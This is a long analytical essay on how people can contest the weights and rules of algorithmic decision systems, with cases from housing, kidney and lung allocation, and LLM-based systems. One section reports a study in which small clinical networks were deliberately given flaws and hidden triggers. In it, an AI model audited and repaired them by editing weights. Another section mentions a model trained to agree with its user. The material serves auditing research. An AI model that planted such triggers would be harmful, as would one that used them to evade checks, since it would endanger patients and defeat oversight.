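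Researchers can also ask people for their rules directly. *Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making* (2020) describes collecting ranked rules of thumb from a small group of affected people. In two applications, the resulting models agreed with participants' pairwise choices nearly as often as models trained on fully labelled examples. Asking for rules seems to better suit people like Keswani's participants, many of whom already reasoned in rules.

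### Estimating the weights of reasons

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), start from cases where the right answer is already known. They represent each case as a graph of reasons for and against the options, together with facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. In their example, someone has promised their mother to eat a piece of cake, but their hungry niece is there too. The niece's hunger (weight 3) and the pleasure she would get (2) favour giving her the cake. She stole a toy that morning, which counts against it (3), but her regret reduces that weight to 1. The mother has cancelled the promise, so the only reason to eat the cake is the person's own pleasure (2). The niece gets the cake because giving it to her scores 4 and eating it scores 2.

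Alcaraz and colleagues estimate such weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The program works with ten candidate sets of weights at a time and counts how many training cases each set decides correctly. It keeps the best sets, combines parts of two existing sets to make new ones, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for up to 100 rounds. With 200 training cases and 50 considerations, the estimated weights gave the right answer in about 90% of new cases. With 100 considerations, accuracy stayed above 80%.

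The program did almost as well when each training answer had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one, so Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that its accuracy didn't come only from the weights. They gave every consideration the same weight, and accuracy was still between 62 and 73%, depending on the formula for combining weights. Much of the accuracy came from the information about which facts favour, oppose or cancel which others, and people have to supply that information by hand.

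All the cases were computer-generated, and the experiments measured whether the decisions were correct, not whether the estimated weights matched those used to generate the data. Quite different weights might have scored as well. An office using the method could therefore say that its weights reproduce the decisions it approves of, but A could ask whether a lower weight on local connection would also reproduce them. The result also suggests that A may gain more by getting a missing fact added to the structure, such as the two years in hospital that explain a short wait, than by disputing a weight.

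### Voting over learned preferences

When people choose different weights, someone has to combine them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to automate this in four steps. The researchers collect choices between pairs of options, learn a model of each person's preferences, merge the models into one, and use the merged model to predict how everyone would vote on a new case. Their data were about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

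Voting rules often pick different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their models every common rule accepts the option with the highest typical value in the merged model. The outcome therefore depends on how the office does the merging. Suppose 60% of residents want a weight of 0.1 on local connection and 40% want 0.6. Averaging gives 0.3, which nobody asked for. Taking the median gives 0.1, so the minority's preference has no effect.

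Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that who takes part, how researchers measure their preferences and which rule combines them are all moral choices, so collecting opinions moves the moral question into these less visible choices without answering it. A housing office, for example, must choose whether to survey residents of the district or everyone who might apply. Residents will presumably favour a higher weight on local connection.

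It is also easy to mistake how many people prefer an option for how much more that option is worth. Noothigattu and colleagues make this criticism of a system that Freedman and colleagues developed in parallel with theirs. Freedman's group surveyed 289 people about eight types of kidney patient and calculated a weight for each type from how often people preferred it. The system used the sum of these weights to break ties between transplant plans that would treat the same number of patients. If 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, the weights are 9 to 1, even if everyone thinks the difference in value between the two transplants is slight.

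### Taking race out of the kidney equation

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The estimate, called eGFR, is given in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A widely used equation from 2009 combined creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The multiplier was estimated from studies in which Black participants had higher measured kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

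Critics objected to using race at all, since it is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's body. They also objected that a higher estimate could delay when a Black patient starts to build up waiting time for a transplant. In the United States, patients who aren't yet on dialysis start to build up that time only when their eGFR falls to 20 or below.

The simplest change would have been to delete the multiplier. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker and colleagues, 2021) compared this with refitting the whole equation without race. The researchers fitted the new creatinine equation to data from 8,254 people and tested it on another 4,050 with directly measured kidney function. The table gives the typical error in each group, in the same units as eGFR.

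| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier alone would have put nearly all the error on Black patients, because the remaining numbers had been fitted with the multiplier accounting for the difference between groups. The refit also changed the numbers for creatinine, age and sex, and divided the error about equally between the two groups. It was less accurate than the old equation for non-Black patients. Whether leaving race out justifies that loss of accuracy is a normative question.

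The effect on individuals can be calculated from the published equations. The table shows 50-year-old men on either side of the transplant threshold.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Patient | 2009 equation | 2021 equation | Meets the limit of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Black | 21.5 | 19.7 | Now does |
| 3.6 | Not Black | 18.6 | 19.7 | Still does |
| 3.5 | Black | 22.3 | 20.4 | Still doesn't |
| 3.5 | Not Black | 19.2 | 20.4 | No longer does |

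The man in the last row has to wait until his kidneys get slightly worse, although nobody had complained about his estimate. Lower estimates can disadvantage Black patients too, because doctors use eGFR to set doses of some drugs and to decide who is healthy enough to donate a kidney.

In September 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the refitted equation and called for wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C. Equations using both markers were more accurate and left smaller differences between the groups. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates from its waiting-time rules in July 2022.

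The network then gave hospitals a year, starting in January 2023, to find Black patients on their lists whom the old multiplier had delayed and to apply for the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and that over 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. Other patients kept their own waiting time but fell behind those who had gained some, and the correction could not help patients who had already died waiting.

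### Two parts urgency, one part survival

Until May 2005, donated lungs in the United States went mainly to whichever suitable local patient had waited longest. This favoured people with slowly progressing diseases, who could survive the queue. Egan and colleagues (2006) describe the replacement in *Development of the New Lung Allocation System in the United States*. Statistical models predicted how many days of the next year a patient would live without a transplant (W), and how many days of the first year after one (P). The lung allocation score was

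100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1095

The 2 reflects a value judgment. The designers calculated the benefit of a transplant as P − W, then subtracted W again to give priority to patients who would die soon without one. The 730 and the 1095 only put the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose one patient would live 200 days without a transplant and 280 with one, while another would live 240 and 340. The first scores 55.7 and the second 53.9, so the first gets the lungs, even though the second would gain 100 days and the first only 80. If W counted once, the order would reverse. No survival data could show which order is right. The decision to stop counting after one year was also normative, because it treated a patient likely to live thirteen months after surgery the same as one likely to live fifteen years.

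Deaths on the waiting list fell from roughly 500 a year to about 300. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis, which often kills quickly, received a larger share of the lungs, and patients with emphysema received a smaller share. The score served some urgent patients badly because the original model underestimated the risk of death for people with pulmonary hypertension. In 2015 the network corrected this estimate by refitting the model and adding measurements such as bilirubin and the pressure in the veins near the heart, but it kept the value of 2.

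The network changed the normative part in March 2023, when it replaced the score with a new one out of 100 points.

| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match (blood type, height, antibodies) | 15 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

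Urgency and survival now have equal weight, and survival is counted over five years. To help choose the weights, the network's lung committee invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the considerations in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process, and simulated the effects of different weights. Even so, early monitoring found that patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than the committee had intended, and the network gave them more points that September.

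### Tests before adoption

Both transplant cases suggest that before the housing office moves 0.1 of weight from local connection to need, it should rerun old applications under the new weights and count how many decisions change. Suppose it has 1,000 old applications and accepted 400 of them.

| Applicants | Refused before, accepted now | Accepted before, refused now |
|---|---|---|
| In the district for under two years | 48 | 3 |
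| In the district for longer | 12 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 45 |

The number accepted rises by only 15, but 105 decisions are reversed. Most of the people who gain a place are newcomers, and most of those who lose one are longer-term residents. If the office has only 400 homes, it must also raise the threshold slightly, and some people just above the old threshold will be rejected for that reason alone.

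The office should then read the files of the 42 longer-term residents who would lose their places. Perhaps 30 of them care for a parent nearby, and local connection was the only criterion that gave points for this. The office could give points for caring under the need criterion instead, and still go ahead with the change. The old files cover only people who applied, so if the old weight discouraged newcomers from applying, the rerun will underestimate how many of them would gain.

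A criterion can also keep its influence after the office removes it. Suppose the office drops local connection and an analyst refits the other weights to old decisions. Longer residents tend to have registered earlier, so the fitted weight on waiting time will probably rise, and they will keep part of their advantage. The office can check by comparing applicants with equal need but different local connection to see how much of the old gap in their totals remains. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since many longer residents have waited longer. The office should object only if waiting time now has more weight than anyone would have chosen on its merits.

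Whether to refit the weights depends on what the analyst would fit them to. Inker and colleagues could refit to measured kidney function, which reduced the harm from removing race. The housing office has only its officers' past decisions, which include the preference for local people that A is contesting. Refitting to those decisions would bring the old policy back, so the office should choose the remaining weights directly.

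The office should record the old and new values, the reason, the objections it rejected and the results of the rerun. Otherwise the next person who contests the weight will have to start again. It should also set a date to review the change and decide beforehand which result would make it reconsider. The blood-type correction came within seven months because the transplant network was already watching for differences between groups.

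Finally, the office must decide whether to reopen past decisions. It can't reasonably evict B, who relied on an offer made under the rules of the time. It could rescore everyone still waiting, or credit people like A with extra waiting time, as the transplant network did. The case for some remedy is stronger if the old value was an error than if the office merely changed its mind, but an applicant who lost out because of an unlawful weight has a good claim either way.

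### Whose objection prevails

In 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old in Philadelphia with cystic fibrosis, needed new lungs. The transplant network offered adult donors' lungs to adolescents and adults first, and it gave children under 12 no lung allocation score because there was too little data to calculate one reliably. Her parents took the case to the press and to court, and a federal judge suspended the rule for her. The network then let other young children apply for exceptions, and Sarah received adult lungs that June.

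The rule may well have been unfair to children, but there were no more lungs than before, so someone else had to wait longer. That person had no lawyer in court and probably never found out. Contesting parameters favours people who can organise, and when a system rations something scarce, they gain at the expense of people they don't know. Tenants' groups and residents' associations can send someone to a meeting about housing weights, but a family that will apply next year can't, because it doesn't yet know it will need to apply.

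Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, accept that some criteria for a good system exclude each other. They want a wide range of stakeholders, not only developers, to negotiate these conflicts, and they match ways of presenting the system to what each group needs to know. This helps participants who understand little of the mathematics, but it does less for people who are absent from the negotiation.

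One reply is that leaving the weights alone doesn't protect absent people either. The present weights already have losers, and whoever set them may also have listened to organised groups. The rerun also makes absent people easier to represent, because the office can see who would lose. Of the 45 losers, 42 are longer residents and many are carers, so the office can ask a carers' organisation to respond or pay someone to argue the losers' side. It could also choose a panel by lot, so that places don't depend on having the time and confidence to volunteer.

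Another reply is to restrict which reasons count. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* draws on the idea in political philosophy that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons they could reasonably accept. When an operator and the people subject to its decisions disagree, the operator has to defend the system with reasons of that kind. The same test could apply to people who contest a weight. "This would get me a home" would fail the test, but "Local connection penalises people who fled violence elsewhere" would pass, because even a longer-term resident who stands to lose a place could recognise it as a legitimate reason.

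The test rules out bad arguments but usually leaves several good ones. Someone who has lived in the area longer can reply that people who depend on relatives nearby suffer more from a move, which is also a reason others could accept. Both sides might then agree that 0.2 is too high and 0.05 too low, but still disagree about the values in between. The office then has to use a vote or an accountable committee to decide, and the losing side is entitled to know which was used and when it can challenge the value again.

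## Systems whose values are learned or written in words

The housing office can recalibrate the weight on need because its program stores the number 0.5 and multiplies every need score by it. Suppose the office replaces this formula with a neural network trained on old decisions. The network passes the facts of a case through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and training adjusts all the weights together. A small network has hundreds of weights, and a large language model has billions. Need might still count for about half in a typical decision, but no single stored number would set that share, and need may matter more for some applicants than for others.

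Applicant A then has to contest something else, such as a curve, an argument or a written rule. That item must be readable and must control the decision, because a clear description of a system may have no effect on what the system does. One can test for control by changing the item and checking whether the decisions it should affect change in the expected direction while the others stay the same.

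### Models made of separate curves

A generalized additive model is a close relative of the office's formula. It replaces each weight with a curve that a program learns from data, and adds up the heights of the curves:

total = f₁(need) + f₂(waiting time) + f₃(local connection)

The curve for waiting time could stay flat for five years and then rise, as the councillor who wanted waiting to count only after five years would prefer. Because the model only adds up the points from each curve, someone who redraws this one can predict the effect exactly. The change adds or removes the same number of points for any two applicants who have waited equally long, whatever their need.

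The best-known case comes from medicine, where American researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Using the rule to send such patients home would have endangered them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

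Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They fitted an additive model, with some terms for pairs of factors, to the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It was about as accurate as less readable methods. Like the earlier model, it treated asthma as protective, but the mistake was in one visible term that a doctor could delete or redraw.

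If the asthma term multiplies a patient's odds of dying by 0.67, a patient whose predicted risk would otherwise be 10% gets a prediction of 6.9%. Deleting the term restores the 10% and doesn't change predictions for patients without asthma. But 10% may not be the right value. Few patients with asthma in the records went without intensive care, so the data can't show how dangerous that would be, and a doctor might reasonably change the term to give 15% instead. Either edit makes the model fit the old records less well, so an analyst who judged the edits only by accuracy on those records would reject both.

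Refitting the pneumonia model to the same records could undo the edit, just as refitting the housing weights to past decisions would bring back the preference for local people. The doctor should therefore edit the finished model and check the curves for related factors, such as an inhaler prescription, because those curves may already contain part of the effect.

### Arguments that a language model writes and scores

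Additive models need facts as numbers or categories, but much of a housing file is text. A language model can read the text and explain its answer, but changing a sentence in the explanation may not change the answer. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind the kidney survey) therefore uses a separate formula to reach the verdict.

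Their system checks whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a more elaborate version, it also writes arguments for and against each of those. The model then gives every argument a base score. The system uses the product formula for support and attack, described earlier, to turn these scores into a final strength for the claim, and accepts the claim if the strength is above 0.5.

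In one of the paper's examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim. A user who noticed faulty reasoning in the argument against the claim could lower that argument's base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which would change the verdict to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for the claim can't weaken the claim, and that raising the score of an argument against it can't strengthen it. This holds because each argument affects the claim through a single path, unlike in the graphs where Kampik and colleagues found that a slightly larger increase could do harm. An edit may still have no effect, for instance when the claim's strength is already 0 or 1.

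The arguments affect the verdict, but they may not affect it much. The claim also has a base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the language model's own confidence in the claim. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 85% of the time when asked directly. The argument system using GPT-4o was right 74 to 76% of the time when it started from 0.5, and 80 to 83% when it started from the model's confidence. That confidence alone gave the right answer 82% of the time, so the arguments added little accuracy.

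In a similar example, the system rates the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works at 0.75, based on a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70. For the formula to give 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, which was already enough for a verdict of true. Anyone contesting the verdict would have to dispute the 0.71, which no argument in the graph explains.

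Each edit also applies to only one graph. The language model writes and scores new arguments for each case, so a successful challenge corrects one decision but does not recalibrate the system.

### Deleting an argument or lowering its score

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) adapts the idea for companies that maintain heating and ventilation equipment. Several agents, which are programs built on language models, argue about how to label a record. An employee can then accept, reject, modify or add arguments before the system stores the label.

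In their invented warranty case, the agents disagree about whether a machine failed because of a drifting sensor or a loose mechanical linkage. Each explanation's score is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. The sensor explanation scores 0.907 and the linkage explanation scores 0.839. One argument for the sensor explanation, with a base score of 0.80, cites a bulletin about sensor drift that turns out to cover different serial numbers. The table shows what their formula gives if the reviewer changes only that argument.

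| Change to the bulletin argument | Score for the sensor | Score for the linkage | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.80) | 0.907 | 0.839 | Sensor |
| Lower its base score to 0.60 | 0.847 | 0.839 | Sensor |
| Lower its base score to 0 | 0.647 | 0.839 | Linkage |
| Delete it | −0.044 | 0.839 | Linkage |

Deleting the argument moves the score more than three times as far as setting its base score to 0, the lowest possible value. This is because the function that keeps strengths between 0 and 1 gives an argument with no support or attack a strength of 0.5 even when its base score is 0, and only 0.73 when its base score is 1. A reviewer who sets the base score to 0 presumably wants the argument to count for nothing, but it keeps about half of its possible strength.

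Deleting this bulletin is right because it doesn't apply to the machine. Neither option suits a reviewer who thinks an argument is relevant but weak, since lowering its score has too little effect and deleting it has too much. The formula can also produce a higher total when one piece of evidence is split into two arguments, even though the split adds no information. Two of the arguments for the sensor, for example, come from the same warranty claim.

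In the working version of the system, the agent that writes an argument also gives it a base score, so the score is not an independent assessment. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that the scores can vary from one run to the next, and suggest that a separate model could assign them using a published scoring guide. Someone contesting a score of 0.80 could then argue that it breaks the guide, not just that it seems high. A reviewer's own arguments enter with a fixed score of 0.85, which also needs a justification. Akhtar and Freeman use synthetic data in both worked cases, and they have not measured whether the process improves decisions.

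### When the name of an option outweighs its definition

An office may prefer to write its rule in ordinary language and let a model apply it. Typed decision models, which several companies released in 2026, are a cheap way to do this. The user supplies a case and a set of options, each with a short label and a written definition, and the model returns a probability for each option. A housing office could label one option "urgent" and define it as "has received valid notice and has nowhere else to go". If A persuaded the office to change the definition, A would expect the decisions to change accordingly.

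Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested whether they do. Jev is the commercial model that introduced this kind of interface. Its internal workings are secret, so they studied LAYA and VON, two open imitations. They varied the labels and the definitions separately on 833 items from three standard tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table gives the share of correct answers for the main LAYA model and VON.

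| What the user supplied | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels and definitions | 85% | 85% |
| Ordinary labels, no definitions | 86% | 51% |
| Neutral labels (A, B) and definitions | 80% | 85% |
| Neutral labels, no definitions | 57% | 51% |
| Each label on another option's definition | 14% | 85% |

LAYA can use the definitions, since its accuracy is 80% with neutral labels, but its accuracy doesn't fall when the definitions are removed and the ordinary labels remain. VON doesn't use the labels at all. The difference comes from one expression in the code, which puts both the label and the definition into the model's input in LAYA but only the definition in VON. Azizi and colleagues changed these inputs without changing either model's weights. When they removed the labels from LAYA's input, its accuracy was 81% whatever the labels were. When they added the labels to VON's input, its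 accuracy with mismatched labels fell from 85% to 23%.

In these tasks a label such as "positive" already conveys most of the definition, so ignoring the definition does little harm. In a second test, therefore, only the definition contained the rule. The model had to decide which customer requests to escalate under policies such as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back". LAYA was right 74% of the time when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89% of the time when they were called A and B. Without the definitions, accuracy fell to 57% or below, so they had some control over the decisions, but the meaningful labels interfered with it.

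These experiments replaced or removed whole definitions, so they don't show how LAYA would respond to the small edit that A wants, but they do show that the office can't assume it will respond as intended. Azizi and colleagues recommend asking the same question twice, with different labels but the same definitions. If the probabilities differ, the labels are influencing the decision. The office should also run old applications under both versions of the definition to see whether the change affects the people A had in mind.

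If labels do interfere, neutral ones are the best remedy when only the definition states the rule. Renaming the options raised LAYA's accuracy by 15 points, compared with about 1 point for telling it to ignore the labels. Negation is a separate problem for both LAYA and VON. Putting "Is it false that" in front of a yes/no question barely changed the probability the models gave, so most of their answers became wrong.

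The study also raises a doubt about Akhtar and Freeman's plan to save effort by letting a model such as Jev handle easy cases and sending only low-confidence ones to the arguing agents. With mismatched labels, LAYA's more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. Mismatched labels are an extreme case, and Jev may behave differently, but an office that relied on confidence this way could give the closest scrutiny to the wrong files.

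### Objecting to one clause of a published document

The companies behind the main chatbots publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A user can agree with most of such a document and object to one clause. The clause affects the model mainly through training, so a company can change the text without changing the behaviour of the model people already use.

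OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a process for changing individual parts of the Model Spec in response to experience and feedback. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the company's main attempt to involve the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, which the participants had not read, and OpenAI looked for places where the two rankings differed.

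They agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers then drafted changes to the text. They also had a language model draft changes and keep those that brought the ranking closer to the public's. The company distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also said it was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Spec, which are the rules users are least able to override.

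This process differs from contesting a clause because the participants said which answers they liked, and OpenAI inferred which words they would have objected to without going back to ask them. That inference is difficult when a clause is vague. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which two careful readers could apply quite differently. When an edit brought the ranking closer to the public's, this showed that a language model interpreted the new text differently, but not that ChatGPT behaved differently.

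Anthropic got a different kind of outside input on its constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for their feedback, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers can report answers that depart from the document. This helps someone who thinks Claude has broken a clause more than someone who thinks the clause is wrong. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suited them.

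An earlier experiment provides better evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The two organisations then trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on questions about nine social characteristics, including age and disability, and did about as well on tests of mathematics and language. But the two constitutions differed in many clauses at once, so nobody can say which clause produced which effect.

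There is much less evidence about single clauses. OpenAI reported in *sharing the latest model spec* that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May, but conceded that policy updates might explain some of the difference. If a company rewrites a clause to match what its model already does, the model will score better without having changed.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested whether models follow the rules their developers publish. They turned each rule into four requests, ranging from a direct question to one that pressed the model to break the rule, and had another language model judge the replies. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict requirements that applied to it in the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in their constitution. The gap doesn't prove that Claude follows rules better, because the documents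 differ in difficulty. The main judge was also a Claude model, and a single model's overall score could change by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale with judges from other companies. Still, GPT-4o's result is a good reason not to assume that a published rule describes what a model does.

A proper test of a contested clause would compare models trained before and after the clause changed, on requests it applies to and requests it doesn't. Some of the material for this is public. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) cites a log of changes to the Model Spec and test data that OpenAI has released for it. Outsiders would still struggle to separate the effect of one clause from the effects of everything else that changed between two models.

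### Editing the network itself

A critic with access to a network's weights could try to change its behaviour by editing them directly. (A related method, activation steering, alters a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the stored weights alone.) In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to repair small networks that screen head and neck radiotherapy plans by editing their weights.

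Each network took eight numbers about a plan as input and either approved the plan for automated planning or referred it to a physicist. It was supposed to refer any plan that met at least one of four conditions, such as setting a goal for a body part missing from the patient's records. The researchers trained 18 networks with deliberate flaws. In 12 of them, one rule had applied during training only when another did, so the network could learn to ignore the first rule and still pass every test on similar cases. Three had the wrong safety threshold for the spinal cord, and three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of one input within which the network wrongly approved plans. Claude received the written rules and the weights, but no data and no way to run code.

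It identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, missing two hidden triggers. It also repaired all 16, typically by changing 3 of the 433 stored numbers. When the researchers checked each repair on about 420,000 plans, the errors caused by the flaw had disappeared. In 14 of the 16 networks, no correct decision became wrong. In the other two networks, 2 and 18 correct decisions became wrong. Retraining on correctly labelled plans also removed the flaws with few new errors, but it changed nearly every number in the network, which makes it much harder for a person to see what the repair did.

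Small edits can introduce new errors. Some of Claude's repairs used weights of 100,000 or more. These repairs worked in the original program but failed in the less precise arithmetic that operators often use to save time. In most of these cases the network approved every plan, including those that a physicist should have seen. Claude was also poor at recognising networks that had no flaw. Of five such networks, it cleared two without being forced to answer and a third when forced, reached no verdict on the fourth, and "repaired" the fifth, which made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

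Nusrat and Nusrat found that ordinary testing against the written rules exposed every flaw in under a second. Reading the weights is therefore more useful for repairing a known fault than for finding one. The comparison was possible because the rules were exact enough to write as a few lines of code. If A objects that a network gives local connection too much influence, someone has to decide how much would be right before anyone can test whether an edit has achieved it. All the rules were yes-or-no conditions, so the study doesn't show that a language model could find and adjust the relative importance of two considerations.

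Size is a further obstacle. The largest network in the study had 4,801 parameters, and the printed weights had to fit into a single request. In the earlier experiments that inspired the study, a language model couldn't tell from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter model had been trained to agree with its user. A person who objects to how a model of that size behaves still has to ask its developer to retrain it, and then test the new version.

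## Whether to contest the decision, a parameter or the whole system

Applicant A can ask the housing office to reverse one refusal, to lower the weight on local connection, or to stop rationing homes by points. Each request needs different evidence. The applicant could spend a year arguing about a weight when the office had misread a date, or win a better weight when the points system would be unacceptable with any weight.

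### Wrong by the operator's own standards

An applicant who contests a single decision has the strongest case when the operator has failed by its own standards, because the applicant then doesn't have to persuade the operator to change its policy. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what such a failure means for predictive systems. They compare the actual decision with the one the operator would make if it knew the true outcome, and with the one it would make if it knew the true probability.

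Suppose the housing office accepts only applicants who have more than an 80% chance of keeping up with the rent, and it refuses applicant H.

| Decision | Rule | H's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Accept if H would in fact pay | H would pay: accept |
| Epistemically correct | Accept if p(x) > 0.8, where p(x) is the true share of people with H's features who pay | 0.9: accept |
| Actual | Accept if p̂(x̃) > 0.8, where p̂ is the model and x̃ is what the office has on file | 0.7: refuse |

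"Normatively correct" here means only that the decision fits the office's own aim of housing people who pay. A refusal can be wrong by that standard and still be epistemically correct. If only 60% of people like H pay, the office was right to refuse given what it knew, even if H would have paid.

### Explanations that reveal an error nearby

H might ask for an explanation of the refusal and look for something absurd in it. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have granted the same person 1,382. This case is extreme because they searched all the refused applicants for the smallest such change, and because the tree was inaccurate. It was right about only 68% of test cases, while calling everyone a good risk would have been right about 70%.

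This kind of statement, which describes how different facts would have changed the decision, is called a counterfactual explanation. The applicant can reasonably say that a bank willing to lend 1,382 should also lend 1,344. But the bank could reply that approving the 1,382 loan would have been the mistake. If two similar people should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, it is wrong about one of them, and the explanation doesn't show which.

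Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between common sense and an explanation shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby. In their counterexample, each person has one feature, x, which equals their true chance of repaying. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, and the bank lends if the estimate is above 0.5. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The bank should have refused both, so the person at 0.2 has found a real error, but correcting it wouldn't get them a loan.

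Two other common methods have the same limit. LIME fits a straight line to the model's estimates around one person to show whether each feature raises or lowers the result. For someone at 0.6, the line slopes down, which wrongly implies that a better record makes repayment less likely, but the bank is still right to lend to this person. Anchors looks for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. This model accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, which conflicts with the sound rule that people below 0.5 should not get a loan, but someone at 0.55 should still get one.

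An absurd explanation is a good reason to examine a decision closely. But most models make some errors, so H needs evidence about H.

### Grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement about H between models that are equally accurate overall. This can arise because developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Suppose the office trains 100 equally accurate models and 30 would accept H. If H should be accepted, 70 models are wrong, and if not, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting H wrong.

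The 30 models out of 100 that would not have refused H are good evidence that someone should look at H's file. They are weaker evidence for reversing the refusal, which the other 70 support. The 30% describes the procedure for picking a model, not the decision it led to. All 100 models could also make the same mistake about H, and then H would have no such evidence.

Wrong facts are a simpler ground for contesting a decision. H needs to see the facts on file and run the model with corrected ones, because an error that doesn't change the result is no reason to reverse it. If the corrected facts do change the result, the office can hardly object without questioning the model it relies on.

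The last ground for contesting a decision is evidence the system never considered. A student whom a program accuses of cheating can produce earlier drafts, and H might have five years of rent receipts. Freiesleben and colleagues defend this ground with a proof that using more features doesn't make decisions wrong more often on average, provided the model uses all the features as well as possible. As stated, the proof guarantees this only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose each of 100 applicants has an 82% chance of paying. The office accepts them all, and 18 fall behind. If the office then learns from receipts that 50 of them have a 90% chance and 50 have a 74% chance, which is below its threshold, it refuses the second group. It now makes 5 wrong acceptances and 37 wrong refusals, for a total of 42 errors instead of 18.

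The extra evidence was still worth having. At a threshold of 0.8, each wrong acceptance counts as much as four wrong refusals, so the total harm falls from 72 to 57. More evidence reduces the harm from errors as the operator weighs them, but not necessarily the number of errors. In practice, the office has no model that includes receipts, so H would have to persuade an official that the receipts matter enough.

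All of this takes the 80% threshold as given. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that setting it is an ethical choice that people can dispute, but they leave such disputes aside. Contesting a parameter begins with those disputes. A complains that local connection counts for too much. Its weight of 0.2 isn't an estimate of anything, so accurate models can't give different values for it.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

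Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, but they set a lower standard. For a decision to be contestable, they require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn it. H's 30 dissenting models would meet that standard.

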